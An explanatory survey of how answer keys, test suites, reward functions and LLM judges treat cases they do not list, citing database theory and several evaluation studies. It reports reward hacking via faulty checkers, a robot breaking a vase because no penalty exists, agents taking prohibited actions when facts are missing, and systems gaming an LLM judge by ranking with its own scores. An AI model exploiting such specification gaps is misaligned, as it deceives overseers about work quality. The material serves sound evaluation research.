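# Completeness assumptions in AI evaluation and reward specification

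## What it means to treat a list as complete

Anyone who evaluates or trains an AI system needs a specification, which is a standard for what counts as good work, such as an answer key, a set of software tests, a scoring guide, a reward formula or a written set of rules. Most specifications are lists, and most of these lists leave something out. A completeness assumption is the decision, usually unstated, to treat such a list as if nothing were missing.

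Suppose an exam asks for a prime number between 10 and 18, and the answer key lists 11 and 13. A student writes 17. The answer is right, but a marker who follows the key will give it no credit. Both answers in the key are correct, but the marker has also applied an unwritten rule that any answer not on the list is wrong. A more cautious marker with the same key might have checked whether 17 was prime. The 17 is an unlisted case, meaning an answer, behaviour, effect or situation that a specification does not mention.

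### Closed, open and locally closed worlds

Database researchers gave the two markers' habits precise definitions in the 1970s. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, a conference paper that appeared in book form in 1978, distinguished two ways of answering questions from a stored set of facts. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever the record neither states nor implies is false. Under the open-world assumption, it is unknown. Formally, let DB stand for the facts and rules in the database and P(c) for a simple positive statement about particular things. Closing the world means adding to DB the set

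{ not-P(c) : DB does not prove P(c) }

and then answering questions from the enlarged collection.

Reiter's illustration has four teachers, three students and a table of four facts about who teaches whom. Under ordinary logic, a query for the teachers who do not teach student B returns nobody, because the table holds no negative facts. The closed-world assumption treats missing entries as false, so the same query returns the two teachers with no entry for B, as any reader of the table would expect. Without the assumption, someone would have to enter the eight negative facts by hand, and in most real domains negative facts far outnumber positive ones. But Reiter warned that the convention "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If the person who compiled the table did not know whether a teacher taught a particular student, the missing entry would still be treated as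 a no.

Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, described how a program can apply this idea by concluding not-P if every possible proof of P fails. In Prolog, a programming language based on logic, "not" therefore means "not provable". Clark also showed that the procedure's conclusions follow from a "completed" database, in which the listed ways for a statement to be true are the only ways, so anyone who uses the procedure is committed to treating the list as complete. An automatic grader that returns a zero when it finds no match in its answer key applies the same procedure, and its users are committed to treating the key as a complete list of correct answers.

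Treating a record as complete can also produce a contradiction. If a database states that a or b has some property without specifying which, neither can be proved to have it. The rule therefore adds that neither does, which contradicts the original statement. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database of plain facts and simple if-then rules. It could happen with an answer key that includes the note "one of these two, experts disagree".

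The two assumptions are extremes, and work on planning software produced a compromise. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, built a program that carried out tasks on Unix computers, where the command "ls -a" lists every file in a directory. After running the command, the program could treat any unlisted file as absent from that directory, while the contents of other directories stayed unknown. It stored a separate record of the topics on which its information was exhaustive, and treated a missing fact as false if it fell under one of those topics and as unknown otherwise. This is the local closed-world assumption, which applies the closed-world rule only to the parts of a record that someone has declared complete. The declaration was justified in the Unix case because the command's output is exhaustive, but such a declaration can lapse. If a program has recorded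 the length of every file in a directory and then compresses one of them, its information about file lengths is no longer complete.

Suppose an airline's database contains only three facts: flight 10 connects Toronto and Vancouver, flight 20 connects Toronto and Boston, and flight 10 serves a hot meal. The airline has declared its list of connections complete, but not its list of meals.

| Rule | Does flight 20 go to Vancouver? | Does flight 20 serve a hot meal? |
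|---|---|---|
| Closed world | No | No |
| Open world | Unknown | Unknown |
| Local closed world | No | Unknown |

The choice of rule can change what a system should do next. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026), which tests whether language models follow these rules, describes a software service that has passed its tests and needs approval before it goes live. The record contains nothing about approval. The system should refuse deployment if the list of approvals is complete, but ask about approval if the list is open.

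### When closing the world is safe

Reiter's example of a sensible closed world was an airline's schedule. A traveller who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse can correctly conclude that the flight does not go there, because the airline creates both the flights and the entries. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) mentions similar records, such as those of a company's employees and orders, the members of a professional sports league, and a university's students, who must formally enroll. In each case the same organization creates both the facts and the list, so any mismatch would be a clerical error. Imielinski (1999), in a short review of Reiter's paper, recalled his observation that queries in SQL, the standard database language, also treat the database as a closed world.

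Records that people compile from the outside can be incomplete. Freebase was a large public database of facts about people, places and works. Nickel, Murphy and colleagues (2015) reported in *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* that it lacked a place of birth for 71% of the people in it, although its design made that field mandatory. A reader who treated Freebase as complete would conclude that those people had no place of birth.

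Freebase could in principle have filled those gaps, but for other relations no full list exists. Razniewski and colleagues call a record complete for a given question if it returns the same results as an ideal record containing everything true. This definition works for siblings or birthplaces but not for hobbies. Albert Einstein played the violin, but nobody can settle whether going for a walk or eating chocolate also belongs on the list. Much of the work that people now ask AI systems to do is closer to listing hobbies than to listing flights. There is no full list of the good summaries of a document or the safe ways to tidy a room, and people disagree about borderline cases.

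Machine-learning researchers also use the name "local closed-world assumption" for a shortcut in which nobody declares which lists are complete. If a database holds at least one value for a person and a relation, they assume it holds all of them. Nickel and colleagues point out that this is valid for birthplaces, since a person has only one, but not for the films an actor starred in. Most answer keys depend on the same shortcut. The marker treats whatever answers the key lists as the only correct ones, which is safe if the question has one right answer and one way to write it.

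Examiners can design questions so that the answer key contains every correct answer. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models on current Australian clinical policy, accepts only exact matches with its key, but most of its 228 answer fields allow only a restricted kind of answer: 85 take a yes or no, 103 a number and 14 an option from a published list. The other 26 take free text. On the questions that contain those free-text fields, mechanically cleaning up the wording would make only 20 of the 458 answers marked wrong match the key. Restricting questions this much works, but it rules out any question that can't be asked in that form.

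### Three effects of the same omission

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare AI systems. Some benchmarks score with an answer key. Programming benchmarks usually score with a test suite, a set of automatic checks that run a submitted program and compare its behaviour with the expected behaviour. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a judge, often a language model, uses to score a response.

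A reward function assigns a number to what a system does, and training adjusts the system to raise that number. Designers can seldom write down everything they want, so they normally use a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) compares the designer to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because his wish left out other things he wanted. Developers now often use the same list to both measure and train a system. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a principal method for teaching language models to reason, the reward is 1 if the response matches the answer key or passes the tests and 0 otherwise.

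Leaving something out has different consequences in these specifications, depending on what the list is a list of.

An answer key is a list of right answers. Treating it as complete means marking every other answer wrong. The resulting error is false rejection, where good work fails because the specification did not list it. This error is common even where answers are short. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of automatic checkers, cites an audit of 226,000 responses that checkers had rejected. Of these, 38.5% were correct, and most of the correct responses had been rejected because of their language, formatting or notation.

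A test suite works as a list of faults to look for, even though it looks like a list of required behaviours. Treating that list as complete means assuming that every other fault is absent. This leads to false acceptance, where faulty work passes because the suite did not check for its fault. For example, a sorting program that drops repeated numbers will pass any suite whose examples contain no repeats. A failed check is evidence that a solution is wrong, but *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a pass indicates only that the checks detected none of the failures they cover. Audits of well-known coding benchmarks have found many tasks whose tests accept a wrong program.

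A reward function is a list of things that earn or lose credit, and a quality missing from it has a weight of zero. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in the way. The robot will probably knock the vase over. An objective about one aspect of a setting "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment", even if the designer never decided that vases are worthless. Because the reward includes no penalty for breaking the vase, even a tiny saving in time or effort is reason enough to break it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing an incomplete reward for long enough leaves the designer worse off by an arbitrarily large amount.

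| Specification | What it lists | How it treats an unlisted case | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Right answers | As wrong | False rejection | The key has 11 and 13, so 17 scores zero |
| Test suite | Faults to look for | As absent | False acceptance | No test repeats a number, so a sort that drops repeats passes |
| Reward function | Qualities that earn or lose credit | As worth nothing | Damage at no cost | Only the box earns reward, so the robot breaks the vase |

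Like a reward function, a rubric gives no weight to criteria that nobody wrote into it. Gupta and Joshi stress that a more accurate judge does not fix a rubric with the wrong criteria.

One specification can also produce more than one of these errors. An answer key that covers only final answers has no entry for reasoning, so a student who reaches 13 by a bad argument gets full marks. If the examiner cares about the argument, this is a false acceptance, produced by the same key that rejected 17. Test suites sometimes reject good programs, typically because they include a test for something the task didn't require. It is therefore worth measuring the false-rejection rate (the share of good work that fails) separately from the false-acceptance rate (the share of bad work that passes). Engineers usually call these the false-negative and false-positive rates.

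### Why omissions matter more in training

In a single benchmark run, a gap in the specification distorts the score only to the extent that the system's outputs happen to fall into it. Training, however, changes the outputs. In a common method, the system attempts a problem several times, and the training step makes attempts more likely if their reward was above the group's average and less likely if it was below. For example, eight attempts might include one correct answer that the key lists, one correct answer that it omits, one faulty answer that the checker accepts, and five plain failures. The two accepted answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, so the average is 0.25. The faulty answer gets the same +0.75 push as the listed correct answer, and the unlisted correct answer gets the same −0.25 as the failures. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes such a checker as penalising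 the model "for behaviour it should be rewarded for". Over thousands of steps, this procedure amounts to a search for whatever the specification rewards, including outputs it rewards by mistake.

Random marking errors do little harm here. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, the rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions, but the model still climbed from about 5% to 72% on a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Omissions are not random. An answer key that omits 17 rejects it every time, and a weak test suite passes the same broken program on every attempt. Such an error "does not average out", as Zhang (2026) observes in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*.

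*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that, in experiments on simple tasks, a deliberately faulty checker that rewarded the keyword "python" left a model with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. The paper also reports that a checker's overall error rate poorly predicted which faults would cause such failures.

Zhang's own experiment found a much milder effect. Zhang trained small code-writing models on identical tasks, with reward based either on the tasks' original tests, about three per task, or on roughly a hundred extra tests per task. In the main model, the weaker tests inflated the reward during training by about 8 percentage points, and close to half of the programs they wrongly accepted had real bugs. Yet the two versions scored only 0.2 points apart on new tasks. The untrained model already produced the wrong programs,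 and they did not become more frequent over 400 training steps.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile such results by asking whether the system can find a rewarded error and reproduce it at will. A system can easily repeat a keyword on every problem, whereas a bug that happens to pass three tests on one task is hard to reuse. This seems the best available interpretation, though 44 of the 46 training studies they synthesized used Qwen models, and few of the models were large. A more capable system might well find gaps that these models missed, and its trainers could have trouble noticing. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what trainers observe during this kind of training is not, in general, enough to detect the errors a checker accepts. The paper's correction requires separate audits of whether the answers are right.

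## Stating which parts of a specification are complete

The first step in writing or judging a specification is to decide which of its lists are exhaustive and record the decision in a completeness statement. This statement names each part of the specification, marks it as exhaustive or partial, and gives the conclusion to draw when something is missing from that part.

### Writing the statement

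*Bridging the Semantic Gap between RDF and SPARQL using Completeness Statements* (Darari, Razniewski and Nutt, 2014) uses a database notation, Compl(P1 | P2), to state that a source contains every instance of P1 that meets condition P2. In the paper's example, a film database has a complete list of Oscar winners, but no source has a complete list of people with tattoos. A query for Oscar winners without tattoos returns every winner who has no recorded tattoo. This includes everyone who belongs in the answer, but any of them may have a tattoo that nobody recorded. Inferring that someone has no tattoos because none are recorded is only as reliable as the tattoo records are complete, and the same is true of inferring that a program has no bugs because none are known.

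For an evaluation, the statement can be a short table. Suppose one benchmark task is to name the countries that border Switzerland and give one reason why Switzerland has not joined the European Union. The answer key lists five countries and three sample reasons.

| Part of the answer key | Status | How to read an unlisted case |
|---|---|---|
| The five countries | Exhaustive | Wrong: "Spain" loses the mark |
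| Accepted names for each country | Partial | Unknown: check whether "Österreich" means a listed country |
| Reasons for staying out | Partial | Unknown: judge a new reason on its merits |
| Other claims in the response | Partial, nothing listed | Unknown: the score is no evidence about them |

Without the table, a marker might treat the whole key as closed and reject good reasons it doesn't list, or treat it all as open and be unable to mark "Spain" right or wrong.

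Sometimes an author knows how many items belong on a list but not what they all are. Razniewski and colleagues call a statement of that number a cardinality assertion. If Marie Curie won 37 awards and a record contains two, the record holds about 5.4% of them. Similarly, an examiner who has found only three of an equation's four solutions can state that there are four, so that a marker knows at most one unlisted answer can be right.

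The same exercise works for a reward function. For example, the robot that carries a box across a room might earn 10 points for delivering it and lose 1 point per second.

| Part of the reward | Status | How to read an unlisted case |
|---|---|---|
| Achievements that earn points | Exhaustive | Worth nothing: moving a second box earns no credit |
| Running costs | Exhaustive | Worth nothing: the designer has decided to ignore electricity |
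| Effects on the room | Partial, nothing listed | Value unknown: a person reviews any run in which something else moved |

In the code, electricity and the vase both have a weight of zero. The designer chose the zero for electricity, but the vase has a zero because nobody thought about vases. The statement records this difference but does not change what the robot learns, because training uses only the weights. A person or a program therefore has to act on each partial row, as the reviewer does here.

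It also helps to record why a part counts as complete and from what date. The designer could reasonably declare the list of effects complete while the robot is in an empty test cell, where there is nothing to break, but the declaration would no longer hold once the robot moved to a furnished room. Darari and colleagues suggest adding timestamps to completeness statements, and the Unix program that Golden and colleagues built attached expiry times to its completeness records.

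### Testing whether language models follow the statement

A completeness statement is useful only if whoever applies the specification follows it, and that is now often a language model. Belardinelli and colleagues built ClosureBench to test this skill separately from others. Each scenario contains a few facts, some if-then rules and a target claim, which the model must label true, false or unknown. The scenario appears in three variants that differ only in the completeness statement: one uses the open-world assumption, one the closed-world assumption and one the local closed-world assumption. A script works out the correct label as follows:

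1. Start with the stated facts and keep applying the rules until they produce nothing new. If the target is among the results, the label is true.
2. Otherwise, if the scenario explicitly lists the target as false, the label is false.
3. Otherwise the target is missing. The label is false if the completeness statement covers that type of fact, and unknown if it does not.

In the earlier deployment example, a service may deploy to production if it has passed its unit tests and has approval. Service F has no record of approval, so the rule does not establish the target claim that Service F may deploy.

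| Assumption | Types of fact declared complete | May Service F deploy? |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | None | Unknown |
| Closed world | All five in the scenario | False |
| Local closed world | Deployment approval and permission to deploy | False |

The third label depends on the declaration about permission to deploy. If the statement had covered only approvals, Service F would certainly lack approval, but the label would still be unknown, because the rule makes tests plus approval sufficient for deployment and there might be some other route. To get a refusal in that case, an author has to add that approval is required or also declare the list of permissions complete.

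ClosureBench has 320 scenarios from eight settings, such as hospital access, library services and procurement. Each scenario has three variants, for a total of 960 instances. In 192 scenarios, the correct label changes with the completeness statement. The other 128 are controls, in which all three variants have the same label because the target either follows from the facts or is explicitly false.

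The controls make ordinary accuracy misleading. A program that ignored the completeness statement and answered "unknown" whenever a fact was missing would get all 384 control instances and half of the remaining 576 right, for an overall accuracy of 70%. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore count a scenario as correct only if the model gets all three variants right. The program would then score zero on the 192 scenarios whose label changes. The table gives each model's average over three runs, in percent.

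| Model | Overall accuracy | All three variants right, where the label changes | Local closure, list complete | Local closure, list open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.18 | 18.23 | 4.51 | 52.43 |
| Mistral Small | 80.38 | 27.60 | 31.60 | 31.25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.31 | 68.75 | 49.65 | 100.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.61 | 77.43 | 62.15 | 100.00 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.59 | 78.47 | 56.95 | 100.00 |
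| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.86 | 99.31 | 99.65 | 100.00 |

As the two right-hand columns show, both DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium always answered "unknown" correctly under local closure when the list was open. When the list was complete, they still often answered "unknown" and got only 50 to 62% right. The prompt named the complete lists and included a reminder that a fact missing from one of them is false, even without an explicit denial. Mistral Small and Llama 4 Scout made mistakes on both open and complete lists.

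Some of these scores are also sensitive to temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on the changing scenarios from 77.43% to 61.11%, while its overall accuracy fell by only about 3 points.

### Acting, choosing a source and updating

Three extensions use the same judgement to decide something else. In one, the model approves a request if the target is true, denies it if the target is false, and asks for more information if the target is unknown. When the complete record already justified a denial, the DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium asked for more information 21 to 23% of the time and Llama 4 Scout did so 46% of the time, while Llama 4 Maverick never did.

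One of the original reasons for recording completeness was to avoid wasting time on needless queries. Golden and colleagues describe a program searching for an Alaska Airlines flight under $80. If the program has a record that the airline's own answer covers all of the airline's flights, it can stop after one query. Otherwise, it has to query travel agents too, and may contact the same agency several times through different directories.

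Another extension splits the evidence between a source that is complete for certain types of fact and a source that is partial. The model has to give the answer, choose the source that supports it and say whether the absence of a fact means "no" or leaves the question open. Mistral Medium gave the right answer in 91.6% of instances but got all three parts right in only 79.3%. DeepSeek V4 Flash had never treated a gap in an open list as a "no" in the basic test, but it treated gaps in the partial source that way in 29.7% of the relevant cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro never made that mistake, but it left the question open in 14.5% of the cases where a gap in the complete source should have counted as a "no". A model's errors on the basic test do not reliably predict its errors when it has to keep two sources apart.

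The last extension uses 100 three-turn conversations. At first no list is complete, so the answer is "unknown". Then every list becomes complete, and the answer changes to "false". In the third turn, a shorter set of complete lists replaces the full one. In half the conversations the shorter set still covers the target, so the answer should stay "false". All six models almost always changed their answer when they should have. But when the answer should have stayed the same, Mistral Medium wrongly went back to "unknown" in 33% of these conversations, Mistral Small in 79% and Llama 4 Scout in 97%. Scout behaved much like a program that returns to "unknown" whenever the set shrinks. When narrowing a completeness statement partway through a project, it would help to repeat which parts still hold.

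The test was controlled and rather artificial. Belardinelli and colleagues generated the scenarios from templates, in stiff formal English, and the extensions involve no real tools. The six models come from three developers, and none is from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score makes it unlikely, though, that the items are ambiguous or mislabelled. Newer models did not simply do better, since Maverick and last-placed Scout both date from 2025 and the other four from 2026. The most important limit is that the prompt always contains the completeness statement, which most real records lack.

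### When completeness is only implied

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested whether models can work out for themselves whether a record is complete. They wrote 2,500 pairs of test cases in ordinary English. Both cases in a pair ask the same question, show the same facts and leave out the item being asked about. The correct answer is "no" in the case where the record covers everything the question asks about, and "unknown" in the case where it doesn't. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both answers right.

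Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5, after giving them the rules of the task and telling them to reason step by step. On pairs that contrasted a complete record with a partial one, the models got 95 to 100% right when the text stated whether the record was complete, but only 6 to 15% right when only the type of source indicated it. They nearly always correctly answered "no" for the complete record, but usually gave the same answer for the partial one.

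This is the opposite of the main error in ClosureBench, where models failed to answer "no" when the statement justified it. The two tests differ in models, wording and allowed answers, so comparing them cannot show what causes the reversal. A general instruction to be cautious doesn't solve the problem. When Min and colleagues told Qwen to default to "unknown", its rate of unjustified "no" answers fell from 26.9% to 13.0%, but its rate of unjustified "unknown" answers rose from 13.2% to 30.6%.

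Some of the pairs involve a record that is complete, but for too narrow a scope. For example, a complete official index of a conference's main-track papers does not show whether another track included a paper with a certain title. With the same rules and reasoning, the models got 75 to 87% of these pairs right. On real conference proceedings, they recognised that a complete but narrower index was insufficient in at least 93% of cases. They recognised that an incomplete selection of titles was insufficient in between 3% (Gemma) and 67% (Qwen) of cases.

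An author should state which parts of a specification are complete, and with what scope, even where the source seems to make this obvious. The word "complete" is too vague without a scope such as "for main-track papers in 2024", which lets a reader check whether a list covers the question.

### Automated judges and agents

A language model that marks answers against a key needs to be told whether the key is complete. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes an ideal judge as one that follows its instructions and marks against the reference answer it receives. By that standard, a judge that uses its own knowledge to overrule the reference has failed. This is reasonable if the key is complete, but if it is partial, the judge will mark correct answers wrong when the key omits them. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging several judges'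 scores doesn't help, because they all share the error.

The judge prompt in *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for second-language teaching, treats the reference as a guide and allows valid alternatives, which in effect states that the reference is incomplete. However, the judge can return only "true" or "false", so it cannot report that the reference leaves a case unsettled. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks language models' claims against evidence, gives its judge a third verdict, "insufficient", for claims that the evidence does not address. Without an explicit rule for such claims, a judge tends to count them as refuted, which makes the tested model look less truthful than it is.

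When an agent looks something up, a missing item may only mean that the lookup failed. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, a method for specifying company AI agents, Song (2026) proposes labelling each required lookup as resolved, empty, failed or out of date. If a facility database times out, for example, the agent must not assume that the facility has no capacity. An empty result counts as a "no" only if the specification's authors have decided that the source covers enough to justify it. Otherwise the agent must name what is missing and either hold off or pass the decision to a person. Song illustrates the method with worked examples but does not test it in a controlled experiment.

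There is better evidence that the problem is real. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 300 tasks in which some fact meant the requested action was not allowed, such as a $42,800 payment by someone with a $30,000 limit. It then removed facts like the limit from the tool responses. Depending on the model, 21.0% to 97.3% of tasks led to a prohibited action under at least one such omission. Several of the worst models often broke the rules even with all the facts available, so missing information was not their only problem. GPT-6-Luna had the lowest rate, which rose from 3.0% to 21.0% with the omissions and fell back to 3.0% when the model could query an audit tool for the missing facts.

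In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) withheld one decisive record from three agents in 43 tasks, and the agents still acted about half the time. Explicitly warning them that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect. Models in ClosureBench asked too many questions and these agents asked too few, but prompt instructions did not reliably prevent either error.

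If a completeness statement is precise enough, it makes more sense to apply it with ordinary code than with a language model. Golden and colleagues' program did this in 1994, and the script behind ClosureBench labels all 960 instances in much the same way. In the Swiss example, code could reject "Spain" and leave the language model to judge an unlisted reason for staying out of the European Union.

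## Scoring answers that the answer key does not list

If a completeness statement marks part of an answer key as partial, an answer missing from that part counts as neither right nor wrong until someone judges it, but the benchmark still has to produce a score. Researchers who evaluate search engines have worked on this problem for decades, because nobody can read every document in a collection of millions to see which ones answer a query. An output that no assessor has marked as right or wrong is called an unjudged item.

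### Five ways to treat an unjudged item

Suppose a search engine returns ten documents for a query. Assessors have judged six of them relevant and one irrelevant, and nobody has looked at the other three. Precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, depends on how those three are counted.

| Treatment | Calculation | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 6/10 | 0.60 |
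| Leave them out | 6/7 | 0.86 |
| Report a lower and an upper bound | 6/10 and 9/10 | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| Have them judged on demand | (6 + newly found)/10 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 or 0.90 |
| Estimate from a judged sample | 0.60 + 0.30 × relevant share of the sample | Depends on the sample |

Search evaluations usually count unjudged documents as irrelevant. This requires no extra judging, gives the same score every time, and is often close to correct, since most documents are irrelevant to any given query. But when it is wrong, it always counts a relevant document as irrelevant, and this mainly penalizes systems that find relevant documents earlier systems missed.

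The rule can also favour systems that offer few answers. *From Lazy to Prolific* (Zhang, Uçar and colleagues, 2024) studied programs that suggest search phrases for items in an online shop, where 89% of items had fewer than five recorded phrases. If the record lists two phrases, a program that suggests only those two has a precision of 1.00. A program that suggests the same two and three other good ones scores 0.40. Zhang and colleagues propose dividing by the number of phrases the shop wants, say five, so that both programs score 0.40. This removes the reward for stopping early, but the three extra phrases still don't raise the score, even though they are good, and nonsense phrases in their place wouldn't lower it.

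Leaving out unjudged documents amounts to assuming they are relevant as often as the judged ones, here six times in seven. That usually overestimates their relevance, because assessors mostly judge documents that other systems ranked highly. A system could also exploit this by returning one document known to be relevant and nine obscure, unjudged ones, which would score 1.00.

Bounds need no assumption about the missing judgements, but they may be too wide to show which system is better. If a rival system has ten judged documents and seven are relevant, its score of 0.70 falls inside the range, so either system could be better. If all ten are relevant, the rival is ahead whether or not the three unjudged documents are relevant.

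Judging unlisted answers on demand gives a single score instead of a range. But assessors must repeat the work for every new system, and they must apply the same standard years later, or the new system's score will partly reflect a difference in marking.

Judging a random sample of the unjudged documents takes much less work than judging them all. Suppose a search engine returns 1,000 documents across 100 queries, of which 600 are judged relevant, 100 are judged irrelevant and 300 are unjudged. Precision could then be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.90. If assessors draw 60 of the unjudged documents at random and find 15 relevant, estimated precision is 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.675, with a margin of about 0.03 either way. The sample must be random for this estimate to hold. Because it gives an average without marking every answer, it can correct a benchmark score but cannot supply the reward for a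 single response in training. It also doesn't show how many relevant documents no system has returned, which is harder to estimate.

However a benchmark treats unjudged items, its results should include each system's share of them next to its score. Readers can then work out the bounds on each score and see whether one system's score depends more on that treatment than another's.

### Pooling and the systems outside the pool

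Search evaluations use pooling to choose which documents to judge. At the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation run by the US standards agency NIST, each participating system submits a ranked list of documents for every query. The organisers take the top documents from each list, merge them into a pool and remove duplicates. Human assessors judge the relevance of the documents in the pool, and all other documents count as irrelevant. The method relies on the systems being varied enough that at least one will rank each important document highly.

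Pooling treats its contributors fairly, since assessors judge the top of every contributor's list. A system tested later may return documents that nobody has judged, and it gets no credit for the relevant ones. Researchers measure this penalty by deleting the judgements of documents that only one contributor found, as if that contributor had never taken part, and then scoring all the systems again.

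Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections*, did this for whole teams, because systems from one team tend to resemble each other. They used two collections of conversations in which a person asks a series of connected questions. Removing a team left an average of about 19 unjudged documents in one collection and 8 in the other. Later in a conversation, the systems' results diverged and the number of unjudged documents grew. Most of the extra documents were irrelevant, but in some cases up to eight relevant documents lost their judgements at the tenth turn.

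Evaluators often measure the damage with nDCG, or normalised discounted cumulative gain, which gives more credit to relevant documents near the top of a list. If g(i) is the relevance grade of the document at rank i, then

DCG@k = g(1)/log₂2 + g(2)/log₂3 + … + g(k)/log₂(k+1)

nDCG@k = DCG@k / (the highest DCG@k that any ordering of the judged documents could reach)

A perfect list scores 1. Suppose each relevant document has a grade of 1, and assessors have judged documents A and B relevant and D irrelevant but have not judged C.

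| System | Top three documents | nDCG@3 if C counts as irrelevant | nDCG@3 if an assessor finds C relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor to the pool | A, B, D | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Newcomer | A, C, B | 0.92 | 1.00 |

One judgement reverses the order by raising the newcomer's score and lowering the contributor's. The contributor's score falls because the best possible list now includes a document that the contributor missed.

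Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, measured how often such reversals happen. They ran 11 search systems on four datasets and had a language model, GPT-4.1, judge the top 100 documents from every system. Five families of systems each used a different embedding model, which represents a text's meaning as numbers, and a sixth family used keyword search. Nelson and colleagues then left out one family at a time and marked every document found only by that family as irrelevant.

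| Dataset | Ranking swaps | Largest nDCG@10 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID (biomedical research) | 10 | 0.055 |
| FiQA (financial questions) | 8 | 0.033 |
| FinRAGBench-V (financial documents) | 1 | 0.012 |
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | 0 | 0.008 |

A swap is a pair of systems whose order changes. Natural Questions had no swaps because the families returned many of the same documents. A low swap count on one dataset therefore does not reliably predict a low count on the next, so an evaluator has to repeat the test for each new collection.

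Judging each family's new documents removed all 19 swaps. The design nearly guarantees this result, because swaps are defined as differences from the ranking under the full set of labels, and judging the missing documents restores that set. The experiment measures the harm caused by missing labels but does not test whether GPT-4.1's labels are correct.

Adding documents to a pool can also change old rankings, because a newly found relevant document changes the best possible score on its query. To check this, Nelson and colleagues added the 11 systems in 500 random orders per dataset. Two systems changed places only if their final scores were within 0.001 of each other.

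### Language models as assessors

Language models have made judging on demand affordable. Nelson and colleagues also used their method to choose a search system for financial news at the bank JPMorganChase. Over four weeks they compared 62 configurations, using 766,350 judgements that cost about $800 in total. Without reusing judgements between systems, they would have needed nearly 3.8 million.

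The main evidence for using language models as judges is that they tend to rank systems much as people do. In the four-dataset study, GPT-4.1's labels and the published human labels put 89 to 91% of system pairs in the same order by nDCG@10 on three datasets, and 78% on TREC-COVID. Most disagreements involved systems too close for the human labels to separate reliably. On a collection from TREC's 2024 track on retrieval for AI-written answers, the system ranking from a judging tool called UMBRELA had a correlation of about 0.89 with the human ranking, where 1 means an identical order.

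The human labels in such comparisons are often incomplete. Natural Questions and FinRAGBench-V have about one document marked relevant per query. GPT-4.1 marked many more, which raised average nDCG@10 by 17% on Natural Questions and 43% on FinRAGBench-V. These figures don't separate the effect of GPT-4.1's leniency from that of relevant documents that people never marked. TREC-COVID has by far the densest expert labels of the four datasets, so it is the best test of the judge, and the judge's agreement with the human labels was lowest there.

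Other studies have found that LLM judges are clearly lenient. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four small open models on passages that TREC assessors had already judged. On a yes-or-no scale, the models rated 19 to 45% of passages too high and only 2 to 11% too low. Their average confidence was above 95% whether they were right or wrong, so an evaluator could not find the errors by looking for low-confidence judgements. Shortening a passage while keeping its meaning also lowered its rating.

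If a judge were equally lenient towards every system, their ranking would not change. Nelson and colleagues found roughly that pattern among their 11 systems. But Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, found that disagreements between people and four older models, including GPT-4o, were concentrated in certain kinds of query, especially requests for definitions, questions about policy and ambiguous wording. A system that does unusually well or badly on those queries could get a misleading score. The choice of measure also matters. On a collection of Brazilian audit-court rules, *NormasTCU* (2026) reports that a language model's labels were good enough to compare systems by nDCG@10, but not by precision or recall over the top ten documents.

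A more serious problem arises when a search system uses the same kind of model as the judge. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, argue that a model that grades relevance is in essence another way of ranking documents, so a system can sort its results by the judge's own scores. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) demonstrates this by using UMBRELA both to re-sort the results of 60 submitted systems and to grade them. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on nDCG, which is nearly perfect, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. A system built this way that one team entered in the 2024 TREC track ranked 5th under UMBRELA and 28th under human assessors.

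Evidence is mixed on how well human and automatic judgements agree about the strongest systems. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) cites findings that they align poorly there, where benchmark users most need agreement. But Abbasiantaeb and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and human labels ranked the ten best systems in exactly the same order by nDCG@5 in one of their two conversational collections.

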